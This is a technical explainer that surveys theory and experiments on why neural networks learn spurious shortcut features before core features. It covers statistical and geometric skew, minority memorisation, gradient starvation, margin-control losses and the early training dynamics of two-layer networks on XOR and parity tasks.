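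An experiment to isolate statistical skew in neural networks used two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one (λ = 1/11). Duplicating an example can't change a maximum-margin solution, because it adds no new constraint. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

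A classifier can rely somewhat on the shortcut without making errors, though. In the equal-sized example, the minority margin, $\ln(1 + 2\lambda t)$, is positive from the start, so the classifier gets all four kinds of input right throughout. The shortcut would cause mistakes only if it became larger in the target or the core feature became weaker. In their network experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues varied the size of the spurious feature at test time as well as its correlation.

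When λ = 0, only the first of the two requirements remains, and the shortest solution is proportional to $(\beta_c, \beta_s)$. Every gradient also points in that direction, so training from zero weights never leaves it. The two features contribute to the output in the ratio $\beta_c^2 : \beta_s^2$. If the shortcut is reversed, the margin is proportional to $\beta_c^2 - \beta_s^2$, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong when $\beta_s$ exceeds $\beta_c$. With $\beta_s = 3$ and $\beta_c = 1$, a source margin of 1 becomes −0.8. More training doesn't help, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the two features.

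The jump between λ = 0 and a tiny positive λ exists only in the limit of infinite training. Once the classifier fits the majority, how much further the core weight grows depends mostly on the minority examples, whose share of the gradient is proportional to λ. The early errors therefore last longer when the minority is smaller.

### When the minority is cheap to fit

Real data have another property, which Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, that can keep the shortcut in the maximum-margin solution itself. A larger learning rate or longer training may therefore not remove every error that shows up on a minority group, as it eventually would in the two-number example.

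Suppose the core feature has many coordinates, such as the pixels of a digit. Let $\|w_{all}\|$ be the length of the shortest weight vector that uses only these coordinates and gives all training examples a margin of 1. Let $\|w_{min}\|$ be the length when only the minority must have a margin of 1 and the majority only has to be classified correctly. A classifier that ignores the shortcut has a squared length of $\|w_{all}\|^2$.

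The alternative is to set the shortcut weight to $1/\beta_s$. This alone gives the majority a margin of 1, but it puts the minority at −1, so the core coordinates have to add 2 for each minority example. The squared length is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta_s^2} + 4\|w_{min}\|^2.$$

With $\beta_s = 1$, $\|w_{all}\| = 10$ and $\|w_{min}\| = 3$, this is 37 instead of 100, so the core-only classifier can't be the maximum-margin solution.

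In the two-number example, the majority and the minority have the same core values, so the two lengths are equal and the shortcut never pays. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required length grows with the number of training examples, which makes a small minority much cheaper to fit than the whole set. They take this growth as an observation and don't explain it, though they suspect that larger sets contain rarer and harder examples. Their theorem then bounds the shortcut weight from below. For $\beta_s = 1$, it is at least about

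$$1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{min}\|/\|w_{all}\|}.$$

The bound is informative only when the ratio of lengths is below 1/4. As the ratio approaches zero, the shortcut weight approaches 1, and reversing the shortcut changes the margin from 1 to roughly −1.

The theorem assumes that the core feature determines the label, has the same distribution in source and target, and is independent of the spurious feature given the label. The spurious feature takes two values and has its own coordinate. The main experiment fits these assumptions closely. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using random ReLU features of the images plus one spurious coordinate. When they tested it with the correlation completely reversed (λ_T = 1), accuracy fell steadily as the source correlation increased. In a less controlled test, they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10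 images. The line's colour was correlated with the class only in training, and a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 10 percentage points on the shifted data.

### Memorising the minority

A classifier can also fit minority examples through accidental details unique to each one. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding weight along one example's noise vector changes the output on that example and barely affects the others. Fitting an example this way memorises it, which doesn't help with new minority examples because their noise is different.

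In their setting the core feature is also noisy, with the wrong sign for 16% of examples even at the lowest noise level their theorem allows. A classifier that uses only the core feature must memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ training examples, so its squared length is at least proportional to $n$. A classifier that uses the nearly noiseless shortcut needs to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared length can be as small as a constant plus a term proportional to their number. When the minority is small enough, the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut.

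The theorem quantifies this when λ is at most 1/2001 and there are at least 100 minority examples. With enough noise coordinates, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing. The error can be below 1/4 when there are no noise coordinates and the loss gives the groups equal total weight.

Their experiments varied the size of the model under the same reweighted loss:

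| data and model | best small model, worst-group error | models with zero training error, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet10 of varying width | 25.6% | over 60% at the largest widths |
| Waterbirds, random features on a fixed ResNet-18 | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labeled by whether their hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In both datasets, the average error fell as the models grew, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger model.

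This comparison depends on the reweighting. A small model can't memorise the upweighted minority, so it has to find a rule that works for both groups. A large model can reach zero training error without such a rule, and its maximum-margin solution is the same with and without the weights. With the ordinary loss, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every size. The experiments therefore show that size can make reweighting ineffective, but not that size causes shortcut learning. In simulated data, removing the spurious signal reversed the trend, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Balancing the groups by discarding majority examples also made larger models better.

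The main limitation is that the core feature is noisy, so some of the reliance on the shortcut is simply good prediction, as with the blurred bird. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in regression between dependence on the spurious feature and test loss, where relying on the feature can improve performance on the source distribution.

### A perfect core feature is not enough

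Puli and colleagues remove the noise from the core feature. Each input is a pair from the two-number example, with $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_s = B$, plus $d - 2$ coordinates of standard Gaussian noise. The core coordinate equals the label exactly, so a linear classifier could classify every input correctly using that coordinate alone.

A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with $B = 10$, $d = 300$ and λ = 0.1 reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of around $10^{-9}$ after 50,000 passes through the data. When tested with λ_T = 0.9, its accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples from the majority group and 30% from the minority group. It had used the shortcut for the majority and noise to fit the training examples in the minority.

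The same comparison of lengths explains why a classifier that uses the shortcut can be the maximum-margin solution. The core-only classifier has squared length 1. A classifier that uses the shortcut needs a squared length of only $1/B^2$ to fit the majority. Each of the $k$ minority examples then needs an extra 2 in margin from the noise coordinates. Because a noise vector has squared length of about $d$, fitting all $k$ examples adds roughly $4k/d$ to the classifier's squared length. With $B = 10$, $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the total is 0.05. The noise vectors overlap slightly, so a real solution needs somewhat more, but it stays well below 1.

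Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature in the maximum-margin solution if the training set is large enough, minority examples make up less than a tenth of it, $d$ is at least $C_1 k\log(3n)$, and $B$ exceeds $C_2\sqrt{d/k}$. Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified constants. Under these conditions, accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%.

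It isn't clear that the experiment meets these conditions. With about 100 minority examples, $k\log(3n)$ is about 800, while $d$ is 300, so the theorem would apply only if $C_1$ were below roughly 0.38. The requirement that the minority be under one tenth is also borderline at λ = 0.1. The experiment shows that training can end with a tiny loss and a classifier that depends on the shortcut, but some of that dependence may come from slow convergence, and that part would be statistical skew.

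### Gradient starvation

The factor $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$ in the gradient may also explain why the classifier picks up the shortcut. The factor shrinks as the margin $\gamma$ grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once the shortcut gives an example a large margin, that example contributes very little to further learning, including learning of its core feature.

In the two-number example with sizes 3 and 1, the margin at λ = 0 reaches 4 at about time 5.8, and the core feature contributes only 0.4 of it. Training on the core feature alone would have brought its contribution to 1.6 by then. At λ = 0.1, the core contribution at the same time is about 1.0, because the minority examples, which the shortcut gets wrong, continue to supply a gradient.

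*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the term more broadly, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Its theorem covers two features in a very wide network that behaves like a linear function of its weights and is trained on the logistic loss with weight decay. If the features differ in strength and training couples them, the stronger one starves the weaker.

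The main illustration uses two classes of points in a plane and a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. Shifting the points slightly made them separable by a narrow gap along the horizontal axis. The network then used only that axis, although a curved boundary would have left a wider margin. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

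Like most of Shah and colleagues' data, this example has no minority group, so it doesn't show why a network would ignore a core feature that could correct remaining errors. (In networks with hidden layers, an early shortcut can also suppress the core feature in other ways.)

### Controlling the margins

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In the plane example, it restored the curved boundary. Puli and colleagues found that it also works on their linear data, but they explain its success differently.

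A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, but one that also uses the shortcut gives the majority a larger margin than the minority. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer coordinates than training examples, the only linear classifier with equal positive margins on all their data is the one that uses the core feature alone. They therefore favour "margin control" losses, which fall until the margin reaches a chosen value and then rise. Spectral decoupling is one of the four they tested. Another, σ-damping, multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then computes the logistic loss.

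They tested these losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain identities correlate with the label "toxic". The table shows mean worst-group accuracy over two random seeds. For the results "with group labels", they used the groups in the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping time. For the results without group labels, they used average accuracy over the classes.

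| dataset | ordinary loss, with group labels | margin control, with group labels | ordinary loss, without group labels | margin control, without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four versions improved on the ordinary loss in every column. The individual differences on CelebA are uncertain, because there were only two seeds and the ordinary loss had a standard deviation of 9.4 points with group labels. Accuracy on the worst group also remains well below 100%, so unequal margins probably explain only part of the failure on these images.

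Ordinary training may sometimes control margins by accident. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under the ordinary loss varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best run used large values of both, and at its best point the majority and minority groups had similar losses. Puli and colleagues think the large values made training too unstable to maximise the margins.

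### Where the explanations conflict

Sagawa and colleagues blame models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data, but Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer parameters than examples can fail too. Their proof still requires the number of coordinates to exceed the number of minority examples by a factor of about log $n$. This narrows the disagreement, because in both cases the classifier needs only enough spare coordinates to memorise the minority, not the whole training set.

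Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut gets a positive weight. Puli and colleagues also object that a classifier with such a weight can still be perfectly accurate on the target, and they give an example. The equal-sized two-number case supports them on this point. But their emphasis on the maximum-margin limit leaves out failures that occur during training, before the classifier reaches that limit. The duplication experiment is good evidence for such failures, because for a linear classifier duplication changes only the path to the limit, not the limit itself.

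The argument that equal margins explain the shortcut better than gradient starvation does is that spectral decoupling works even on linear data that violate an assumption of the gradient starvation theorem. This shows that the theorem is too narrow, but the mechanism behind it, in which well-fitted examples stop contributing to the gradient, doesn't depend on that assumption.

The success of margin control also doesn't show whether the preference for unequal margins or slow convergence is responsible, because the penalty removes both. In the two-number example, adding a penalty on the squared output gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. If both groups are present, they can both reach that margin only if the shortcut weight is zero, and training now approaches this solution exponentially fast instead of taking over $10^{48}$ units of time. At λ = 0 the penalty removes neither, because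 every combination of the two features with the right total margin is equally good, and training from zero keeps the original ratio of 9 to 1.

The model in the online XOR example cannot memorise its training data, because online SGD uses each sample only once. For this example, that rules out both the explanation of Sagawa and colleagues and the maximum-margin argument of Puli and colleagues. The remaining explanation is that the shortcut grows faster early in training and the gradients then shrink.

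## How does a two-layer network come to learn the shortcut first?

In the linear examples, the core feature's weight grew from the first step. In the XOR example, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ can produce this growth, because the label times either coordinate averages zero. The label times $x_3$, however, averages 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 at λ = 0.1.

LaBonte and Muthukumar trace how this difference affects the weights of a two-layer network early in training, which they divide into Phase Ia and Phase Ib. Their analysis of Phase I holds for any fixed λ below 1/2, including λ = 0.1. Only the analysis of the later Phase II requires λ to shrink as $d$ grows.

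### The first gradient step

Each neuron starts with a weight vector $w$ of length θ in a random direction and an output weight $a$ of +θ or −θ. With $d = 100$ coordinates, the typical size of a weight in $w$ is $\theta/\sqrt{d} = 0.1\,\theta$ for every coordinate.

While the network's output is close to zero and all examples count equally, a gradient step moves the neuron's weights in the direction

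$$-\nabla_w L \approx a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\;\mathbf{1}(w^\top x > 0)\;x\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 on inputs that activate the neuron and 0 on the rest. (LaBonte and Muthukumar double the logistic loss and multiply the gradient by the number of neurons, which removes two constants.) This approximates the loss and not the network: the ReLU stays in place, and the indicator comes from it.

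For the weight on $x_3$, nearly all examples agree. In 90% of them $y$ and $x_3$ have the same sign, so each of these pushes the weight in the direction of $a$, while the other 10% push it the opposite way. A random neuron is active on about half of the inputs, and the total push is

$$a\left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right) = 0.4\,a,$$

plus a correction that is negligible here.

For the core feature, most of the pushes cancel. The inputs with label +1 are of two kinds, $(x_1, x_2) = (+1, -1)$ and $(-1, +1)$. In a neuron with positive $a$, examples of the first kind push the weights towards the direction $x_1 - x_2$, and examples of the second push them equally hard in the opposite direction. If the neuron were active equally often on both kinds, these pushes would cancel completely.

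A random neuron isn't perfectly balanced, however. If its weights lean towards $x_1 - x_2$ by the typical amount for $d = 100$, it is active on about 56% of the inputs of one kind and 44% of the other. The imbalance leaves a small push that increases the lean. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate its size as

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\,|a|\;\mathbb{P}\Big(|w^\top \xi + w_3| \le \sqrt2\,\|w_{sig}\|\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the noise part of the input, and $w_{sig}$ is the part of the weight vector along $x_1 - x_2$ (or along $x_1 + x_2$ for neurons with negative $a$, which have to respond to the label −1). The probability is the chance that the lean determines whether the neuron is active. It is about 0.11 at the start, so the push is about $0.04\,|a|$.

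The shortcut's push is therefore ten times the core feature's. In general the ratio is of order $\sqrt d$, because in more dimensions a random direction has, on average, a smaller component along any given direction.

This also explains why the values of $G$, 0.200 for $x_3$ and 0.177 for $x_1 - x_2$, understate the shortcut's advantage. They are for neurons that already point exactly in these directions. A random neuron in 100 dimensions points in neither, and most of the difference arises before it reaches either direction. By the same calculation, the push on $x_3$ is the larger one at the start whenever 1/2 − λ exceeds 0.04, which is true even if the coordinate agrees with the label on only 55% of the source examples.

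Sampling noise widens the difference. A push estimated from a batch of $m$ examples has an error of roughly $0.7\,|a|/\sqrt m$, or $0.01\,|a|$ for the batches of 5,000 in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation. The shortcut's push is 40 times this error, while the core feature's is only 4 times. With batches of 100, the error in a single step would exceed the core push. A proof for XOR needs batches larger than $d$ because the core push shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ and the error like $1/\sqrt m$. For Phase I, LaBonte and Muthukumar require $m$ to exceed $d$ by a factor of a power of $\log d$.

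### Phase Ia: the signs line up

The push on a neuron's $x_3$ weight has the same sign as the neuron's output weight $a$, but the $x_3$ weight starts with a random sign. In about half of the neurons the two signs differ, so the $x_3$ weight first shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign.

This takes very little time. A typical weight of $0.1\,\theta$ under a push of $0.4\,\theta$ reaches zero after 0.25 units of training time, which is five steps at the simulation's learning rate of 0.05. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the signs match in every neuron after

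$$T_{Ia} \asymp \frac{\sqrt{\log d}}{\sqrt d\;\eta}$$

steps, where $\asymp$ means "equal up to constant factors as $d$ grows". The factor $\sqrt{\log d}$ allows for the neurons that happen to start with an unusually large weight on the wrong side. The output weight keeps its sign throughout. It starts about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the weight on $x_3$, so it has barely changed by the time the smaller weight has crossed zero.

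Once the signs match, the neurons form a rough version of the shortcut network $\sigma(x_3) - \sigma(-x_3)$. Neurons with positive $a$ respond more strongly when $x_3 = +1$ and raise the output, while those with negative $a$ respond more strongly when $x_3 = -1$ and lower it. But the weights on $x_3$ are still tiny, and noise dominates every neuron.

### Phase Ib: geometric growth

The push on $x_3$ is proportional to $a$, and $a$ also grows. Scaling up a ReLU neuron's input weights has the same effect on the output as scaling up its output weight, and because of this $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ increase at the same rate under small gradient steps. They start equal and so stay equal. The noise part of $w$ keeps a length of about θ, since no noise coordinate predicts the label alone or together with one other coordinate. (Proving this with the shortcut present is one of the harder parts of the argument.)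 The size of $a$ is therefore θ plus the shortcut weight $|w_{sp}|$, up to a constant factor, which gives LaBonte and Muthukumar's recurrence for the weight on $x_3$ at step $t$:

$$w_{sp}^{(t+1)} - w_{sp}^{(t)} \asymp \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(a)\,\big(|w_{sp}^{(t)}| + \theta\big).$$

For the core weight they prove an upper bound of the same shape, in which $C$ is a large constant and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor":

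$$\|w_{sig}^{(t+1)} - w_{sig}^{(t)}\| \lesssim \eta\,\|w_{sig}^{(t)}\| + \eta\,\theta\,\frac{\log^C d}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each recurrence has a term proportional to the weight itself, which makes the weight grow by a roughly constant percentage per step. This term is of the same order for both features. Each recurrence also has a driving term that doesn't depend on how much of the feature the neuron has already learned. The driving term is $\eta\theta$ for the shortcut, and it is smaller by a factor of order $d^{-1/2}$ for the core feature, ignoring logarithmic factors.

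The driving term gives the shortcut its head start. It lifts the weight on $x_3$ from $\theta/\sqrt d$ to about θ in a constant amount of training time, and geometric growth continues from there. Reaching $\theta\log^C d$ then takes a time proportional to the logarithm of $\log^C d$, so Phase Ib lasts

$$T_{Ib} \asymp \frac{\log\log d}{\eta}$$

steps. By its end the core weight is at most of order $\theta\log^{2C}(d)/\sqrt d$, still only a power of $\log d$ above its starting size. The weight on $x_3$ now exceeds everything else in the neuron, including the noise. On nearly all inputs the sign of the network's output is the sign of $x_3$, with positive margins in the majority group and negative margins in the minority group.

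All of this happens in a small part of the training run, which lasts on the order of $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. In Glasgow's analysis of XOR without a shortcut, the approximation that all examples count equally stays useful for about that many steps. With the shortcut, it fails after only about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps because the output becomes large much sooner.

These results are for very large $d$, and the proof guarantees little at $d = 100$. The driving term for the core feature carries the factor $\log^C(d)/\sqrt d$, and even if $C$ were only 2, this factor would drop below 1 only when $d$ passed about 5,500. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation, which started from θ = 0.01, is better evidence for $d = 100$. As predicted, some of the weights on $x_3$ touch zero and turn around in the first few steps, and then all of them grow exponentially past the other components.

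### How far behind the core feature falls

LaBonte and Muthukumar stress that nothing suppresses the core feature during Phase I. It grows too, but from a much smaller driving term. Their gradient formulas make it possible to check this at $d = 100$. For very small steps, and for a neuron whose weight on $x_3$ has just crossed zero, the recurrence for the shortcut has the solution

$$|w_{sp}| = \theta\,\sinh\!\big((\tfrac12 - \lambda)\,\eta t\big).$$

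This is linear at first, while the driving term dominates, and exponential later. The table gives the weights of such a neuron as multiples of θ, for λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The core weight starts at its typical size, and the calculation ignores sampling noise.

| steps | shortcut weight | core weight | core weight if x3 were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
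| 50 | 1.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 3.63 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

For the first 50 steps, the core weight grows almost exactly as it would without a shortcut, but by step 50 the shortcut weight is 4.5 times as large.

By step 100, "not suppressed" no longer quite describes the core weight, which has stalled at 0.35, less than half of what it would have reached on its own. It stalls because the probability in the formula for the core push depends on $w_3$, the weight on $x_3$. Once $w_3$ exceeds the typical size of the noise, $x_3$ almost alone determines whether the neuron is active. A neuron with positive $a$ is then active on practically all majority examples with label +1, both the $(+1,-1)$ kind and the $(-1,+1)$ kind, and their pushes cancel again.

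This doesn't contradict the proof, since the recurrence for the core feature is only an upper bound. But it suggests that the boundary between a feature that is late and a feature that is held back lies inside Phase Ib, at the point where the shortcut takes over a neuron's activation. (In Phase II, the large majority margins add a second cause.)

### Shortcuts and core features of higher degree

XOR is the product of two coordinates. Qiu and colleagues study the more general case in which both features are parities: the core feature is a product of $c$ coordinates, the shortcut is a product of $s$ different ones, and the remaining coordinates are noise. They calculate the gradient at the start of training, when each weight is +1 or −1 and the neurons are arranged in pairs that cancel, making the network's output exactly zero.

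A neuron with all its weights at +1 is active when more than half of the $n$ coordinates are +1, so its activation is a majority vote. For a coordinate $x_j$ of the core feature, the label times $x_j$ is the product of the other $c - 1$ coordinates. The gradient therefore pushes the weight on $x_j$ only to the extent that the majority vote correlates with that product. With $c = 2$, the product is just the other coordinate, and the correlation is the slight one from the XOR example. With larger $c$, the majority vote has to correlate with a product of more coordinates.

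Let $\xi_k$ be the correlation between the majority vote and a product of $k$ coordinates. Compared with the push on an irrelevant coordinate, the extra push in absolute size is

$$\text{shortcut: } \left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right)|\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}|, \qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\,|\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}|.$$

For products much shorter than $n$, $\xi_k$ shrinks by a factor of order $n$ each time $k$ increases by two. The shortcut's initial advantage is therefore of order $(1-2\lambda)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$. The difference in degree, $c-s$, appears in the exponent of $n$, while the number of examples that support a feature affects the advantage only through the factor $1-2\lambda$.

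With $s = 2$, $c = 4$, λ = 0.1 and $n = 101$ (the formula needs an odd number), the majority vote has a correlation of 0.080 with a single coordinate, −0.0008 with a product of three and 0.00002 with a product of five. The extra push is then 0.032 for the shortcut and 0.0004 for the core feature, a ratio of 78. The shortcut would still have the larger push if it agreed with the label on only a little over 50.5% of the examples, but its lead would be undetectable in practice because both pushes would be far below the sampling error of a batch of 5,000. At λ = 0.1, only the shortcut's push is above that error.

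The XOR example is the case $s = 1$, $c = 2$. Qiu and colleagues prove their result only for even degrees, but the same rule gives $n^{1/2}$ here, which is the factor of $\sqrt d$ that LaBonte and Muthukumar find.

A larger gradient at the first step does not by itself establish which feature the network learns. To prove that it learns the shortcut, Qiu and colleagues use layer-wise training, an artificial procedure that takes a single gradient step on the hidden layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, freezes the hidden layer and then trains only the output weights. They prove that under this procedure a network learns the shortcut parity when $c$ is much larger than $s$, with a number of samples that grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $s$. The proof doesn't cover ordinary training, in which the hidden layer keeps changing, but their experiments with ordinary SGD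 agree with the result. With a shortcut of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the network's predictions followed the shortcut completely before it had learned anything of the core feature.

The starting gradients explain another of their findings less well. The strength of the correlation had little effect on how fast the network learned the core feature until the shortcut agreed with the label on about 80% of the examples, after which the effect was large. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut's gradient may exceed the core feature's only above some such threshold. However, the formula puts the threshold at 50.5% for degrees 2 and 4, and near 80% only when the degrees are close in relative terms, such as 8 and 10 among 21 coordinates (82%). The sudden change therefore probably has a different cause in most cases.

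### When the shortcut does not come first

By the same reasoning, the shortcut should have no lead when some part of the core feature is just as simple. Qiu and colleagues tested such a case with staircase functions. The label was the sign of a degree-14 staircase, and the shortcut was the sign of a degree-7 staircase with λ = 0.1. The network learned both features at the same time, despite the difference in degree.

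The sign of a staircase correlates with its first coordinate alone, however long the staircase is. Here, the label has a correlation of 0.21 with the first coordinate of the core feature and 0.25 with the first coordinate of the shortcut, so the initial gradients toward the two are almost equal. Degree is therefore a poor predictor of which feature the network learns first, because it measures the longest product in a function, while the first gradient steps depend on the shortest product that correlates with the label.

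Qiu and colleagues argue that real images are closer to staircases than to parities, because training curves on real data look more like those for staircases. If so, "shortcut first, core feature second" describes one end of a range, and methods that stop training early to find the minority examples depend on being near that end.

### Early training as a linear model

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different simplification. It builds on a proof by Hu and colleagues (2020) that a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs early in training. A linear model trained on the XOR example could learn only $x_3$, because the label times the input averages to zero in every other coordinate.

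Their own data don't contain an XOR. Each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$ that identifies the class, a spurious vector $v_s$ that both classes share in different proportions, and Gaussian noise, with the vectors at right angles to each other. For two classes of equal size and a shortcut with two values, their theorem says that after $t$ steps the contributions to the output are approximately

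$$\text{core: } \kappa\,t\,\|v_c\|^2, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \kappa\,t\,(1-2\lambda)\,\|v_s\|^2,$$

where the constant κ is the same in both and depends on the learning rate, the dimension and the activation function. Both contributions grow in a straight line. The shortcut's is proportional to its correlation with the label and to the square of its size.

These relative rates, now proved for a network with a hidden layer, are the same as in the two-number linear classifier, so the core feature again contributes more when the two features are equal in size. In the XOR example, the shortcut leads at equal size because the core feature has no linear part. However strong the shortcut's correlation with the label, a network therefore learns it first only if it is larger or simpler than the core feature.

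The theorem needs more than $d$ training examples and more than $d$ neurons, both by a small power of $d$, and it covers a number of steps of order $\sqrt{d^{1-\alpha}/\eta}$ for a constant $\alpha$ below 1/4. It uses the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$, instead of the logistic loss. This difference has little effect at first, because when the output is zero, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to the output is $-y$, the same as for LaBonte and Muthukumar's doubled logistic loss, and the two derivatives differ only once the output has grown.

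A linear approximation of the network can show that the shortcut comes first, but not how far behind the core feature is or when it would catch up. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, which uses the standard loss and trains both layers at once, the core feature gets a push of order $1/\sqrt d$ that can build up over time. In a linear approximation to the XOR example, that push would be exactly zero.

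As the shortcut's contribution grows, it raises the network's output for majority examples of a class and lowers it for minority examples of the same class. Yang and colleagues prove as a corollary that the two groups become separable by the network's output within this early period, provided that the majority is sufficiently larger than the minority relative to the noise. The core feature contributes equally to every example in a class, so its contribution cancels when the groups are compared. The groups can therefore be clearly separable even if the shortcut doesn't outweigh the core feature and the network still classifies both groups correctly.

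Another experiment used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits in which most images of a class share a colour. Red was the majority colour of one class, and up to the second pass through the data, the network's output for that class depended almost entirely on whether the image was red. During this period, the majority and minority groups formed separate clusters. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the shape of a digit isn't a single fixed vector. The experiment also can't show whether the network learned colour first because it is a linear feature or because it is a larger one, since in these images it is probably both.

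## Why does learning the shortcut hold back the core feature?

By the end of Phase I, the network predicts from $x_3$, and the XOR weights have barely grown. The shortcut then gives most of the examples a large margin, and gradient starvation slows the learning of XOR, the core feature. Without this slowdown, the late start wouldn't matter much.

### The reduction factor

The factor $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$ from the linear classifier, which scales each example's contribution to the gradient, starts at about 1/2. Suppose the network then learns to output $k\,x_3$ for some confidence $k$. Majority examples now have margin $k$, and minority examples have margin $-k$.

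The source loss of such a predictor is lowest at $k = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is the 2.2 found earlier for λ = 0.1. Qiu and colleagues prove that no predictor that depends only on the spurious feature can have a lower loss. At this confidence the two pulls are

$$\text{majority: } \frac{1}{1+e^{k}} = \lambda, \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-k}} = 1-\lambda.$$

With λ = 0.1, the pull of a majority example has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, while that of a minority example has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Examples from both groups push the core feature in the right direction, so their contributions add up. The majority makes up 1 − λ of the data and pulls with strength λ. The minority makes up λ of the data and pulls with strength 1 − λ. The total is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with 1/2 at the start, so the gradient on the core feature has shrunk by a factor of

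$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

The last column of the table shows how many times as long the core feature would take at this reduced rate.

| minority share λ | shortcut's best confidence | reduction factor | time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 25 |

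At the shortcut's best confidence, the two groups have equal total pull, 0.09 each at λ = 0.1. They push the weight on $x_3$ in opposite directions, so it stops growing. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient for the rest of the network then has exactly the direction it would have at λ = 1/2, where the data are balanced, but is shorter. The rest of the network therefore trains as if $x_3$ were noise and the learning rate were 0.36 times as large.

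This derivation assumes the network splits into one part that computes the best shortcut predictor and another part whose output is still close to zero. If the shortcut part is more confident than it should be, the factor is smaller, but it can't fall below 2λ, because the minority examples would still contribute to the gradient at full strength even if that confidence were infinite.

The reduction becomes milder as the core feature starts to contribute to the margin. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for this later stage, which compares the gradient with the one at λ = 1/2 for the same core margin. Solving it for λ = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.48 when the core feature contributes a margin of 1 and 0.55 when it contributes 2. The limit is 0.6, the square root of 0.36. (They also state that the best contribution from the shortcut goes to zero in this limit. Their loss formula gives $\tfrac12\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$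 instead, or 1.1, the level at which the shortcut's weight settled in the equal-sized linear example.)

### Phase II

Qiu and colleagues assume that the network has already learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove what happens when a network gets there by ordinary training. Their Phase II starts where Phase Ib ends and takes up most of the training run:

$$T_{II} \asymp \frac1\eta\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d} + \log\frac1\theta\right)$$

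steps, where θ is the size of the initial weights.

At this point, only neurons with positive output weights are active when $x_3 = +1$, and only those with negative output weights are active when $x_3 = -1$. A neuron's output weight is almost as large as its weight $w_{sp}$ on $x_3$, so each active neuron contributes a term of size about $w_{sp}^2$, with the same sign as $x_3$, to the network's average. About half of the neurons are active on any input, so the output is close to $\bar\gamma\,x_3$, where $\bar\gamma$ is half the average of $w_{sp}^2$ over all neurons.

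Since the output depends on $x_3$ and not on the label, the majority group has margin $\bar\gamma$ and the minority group has margin $-\bar\gamma$. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this holds for nearly all inputs, with a relative error below $1/\log^2 d$, if the network has more than about $\log^5 d$ neurons.

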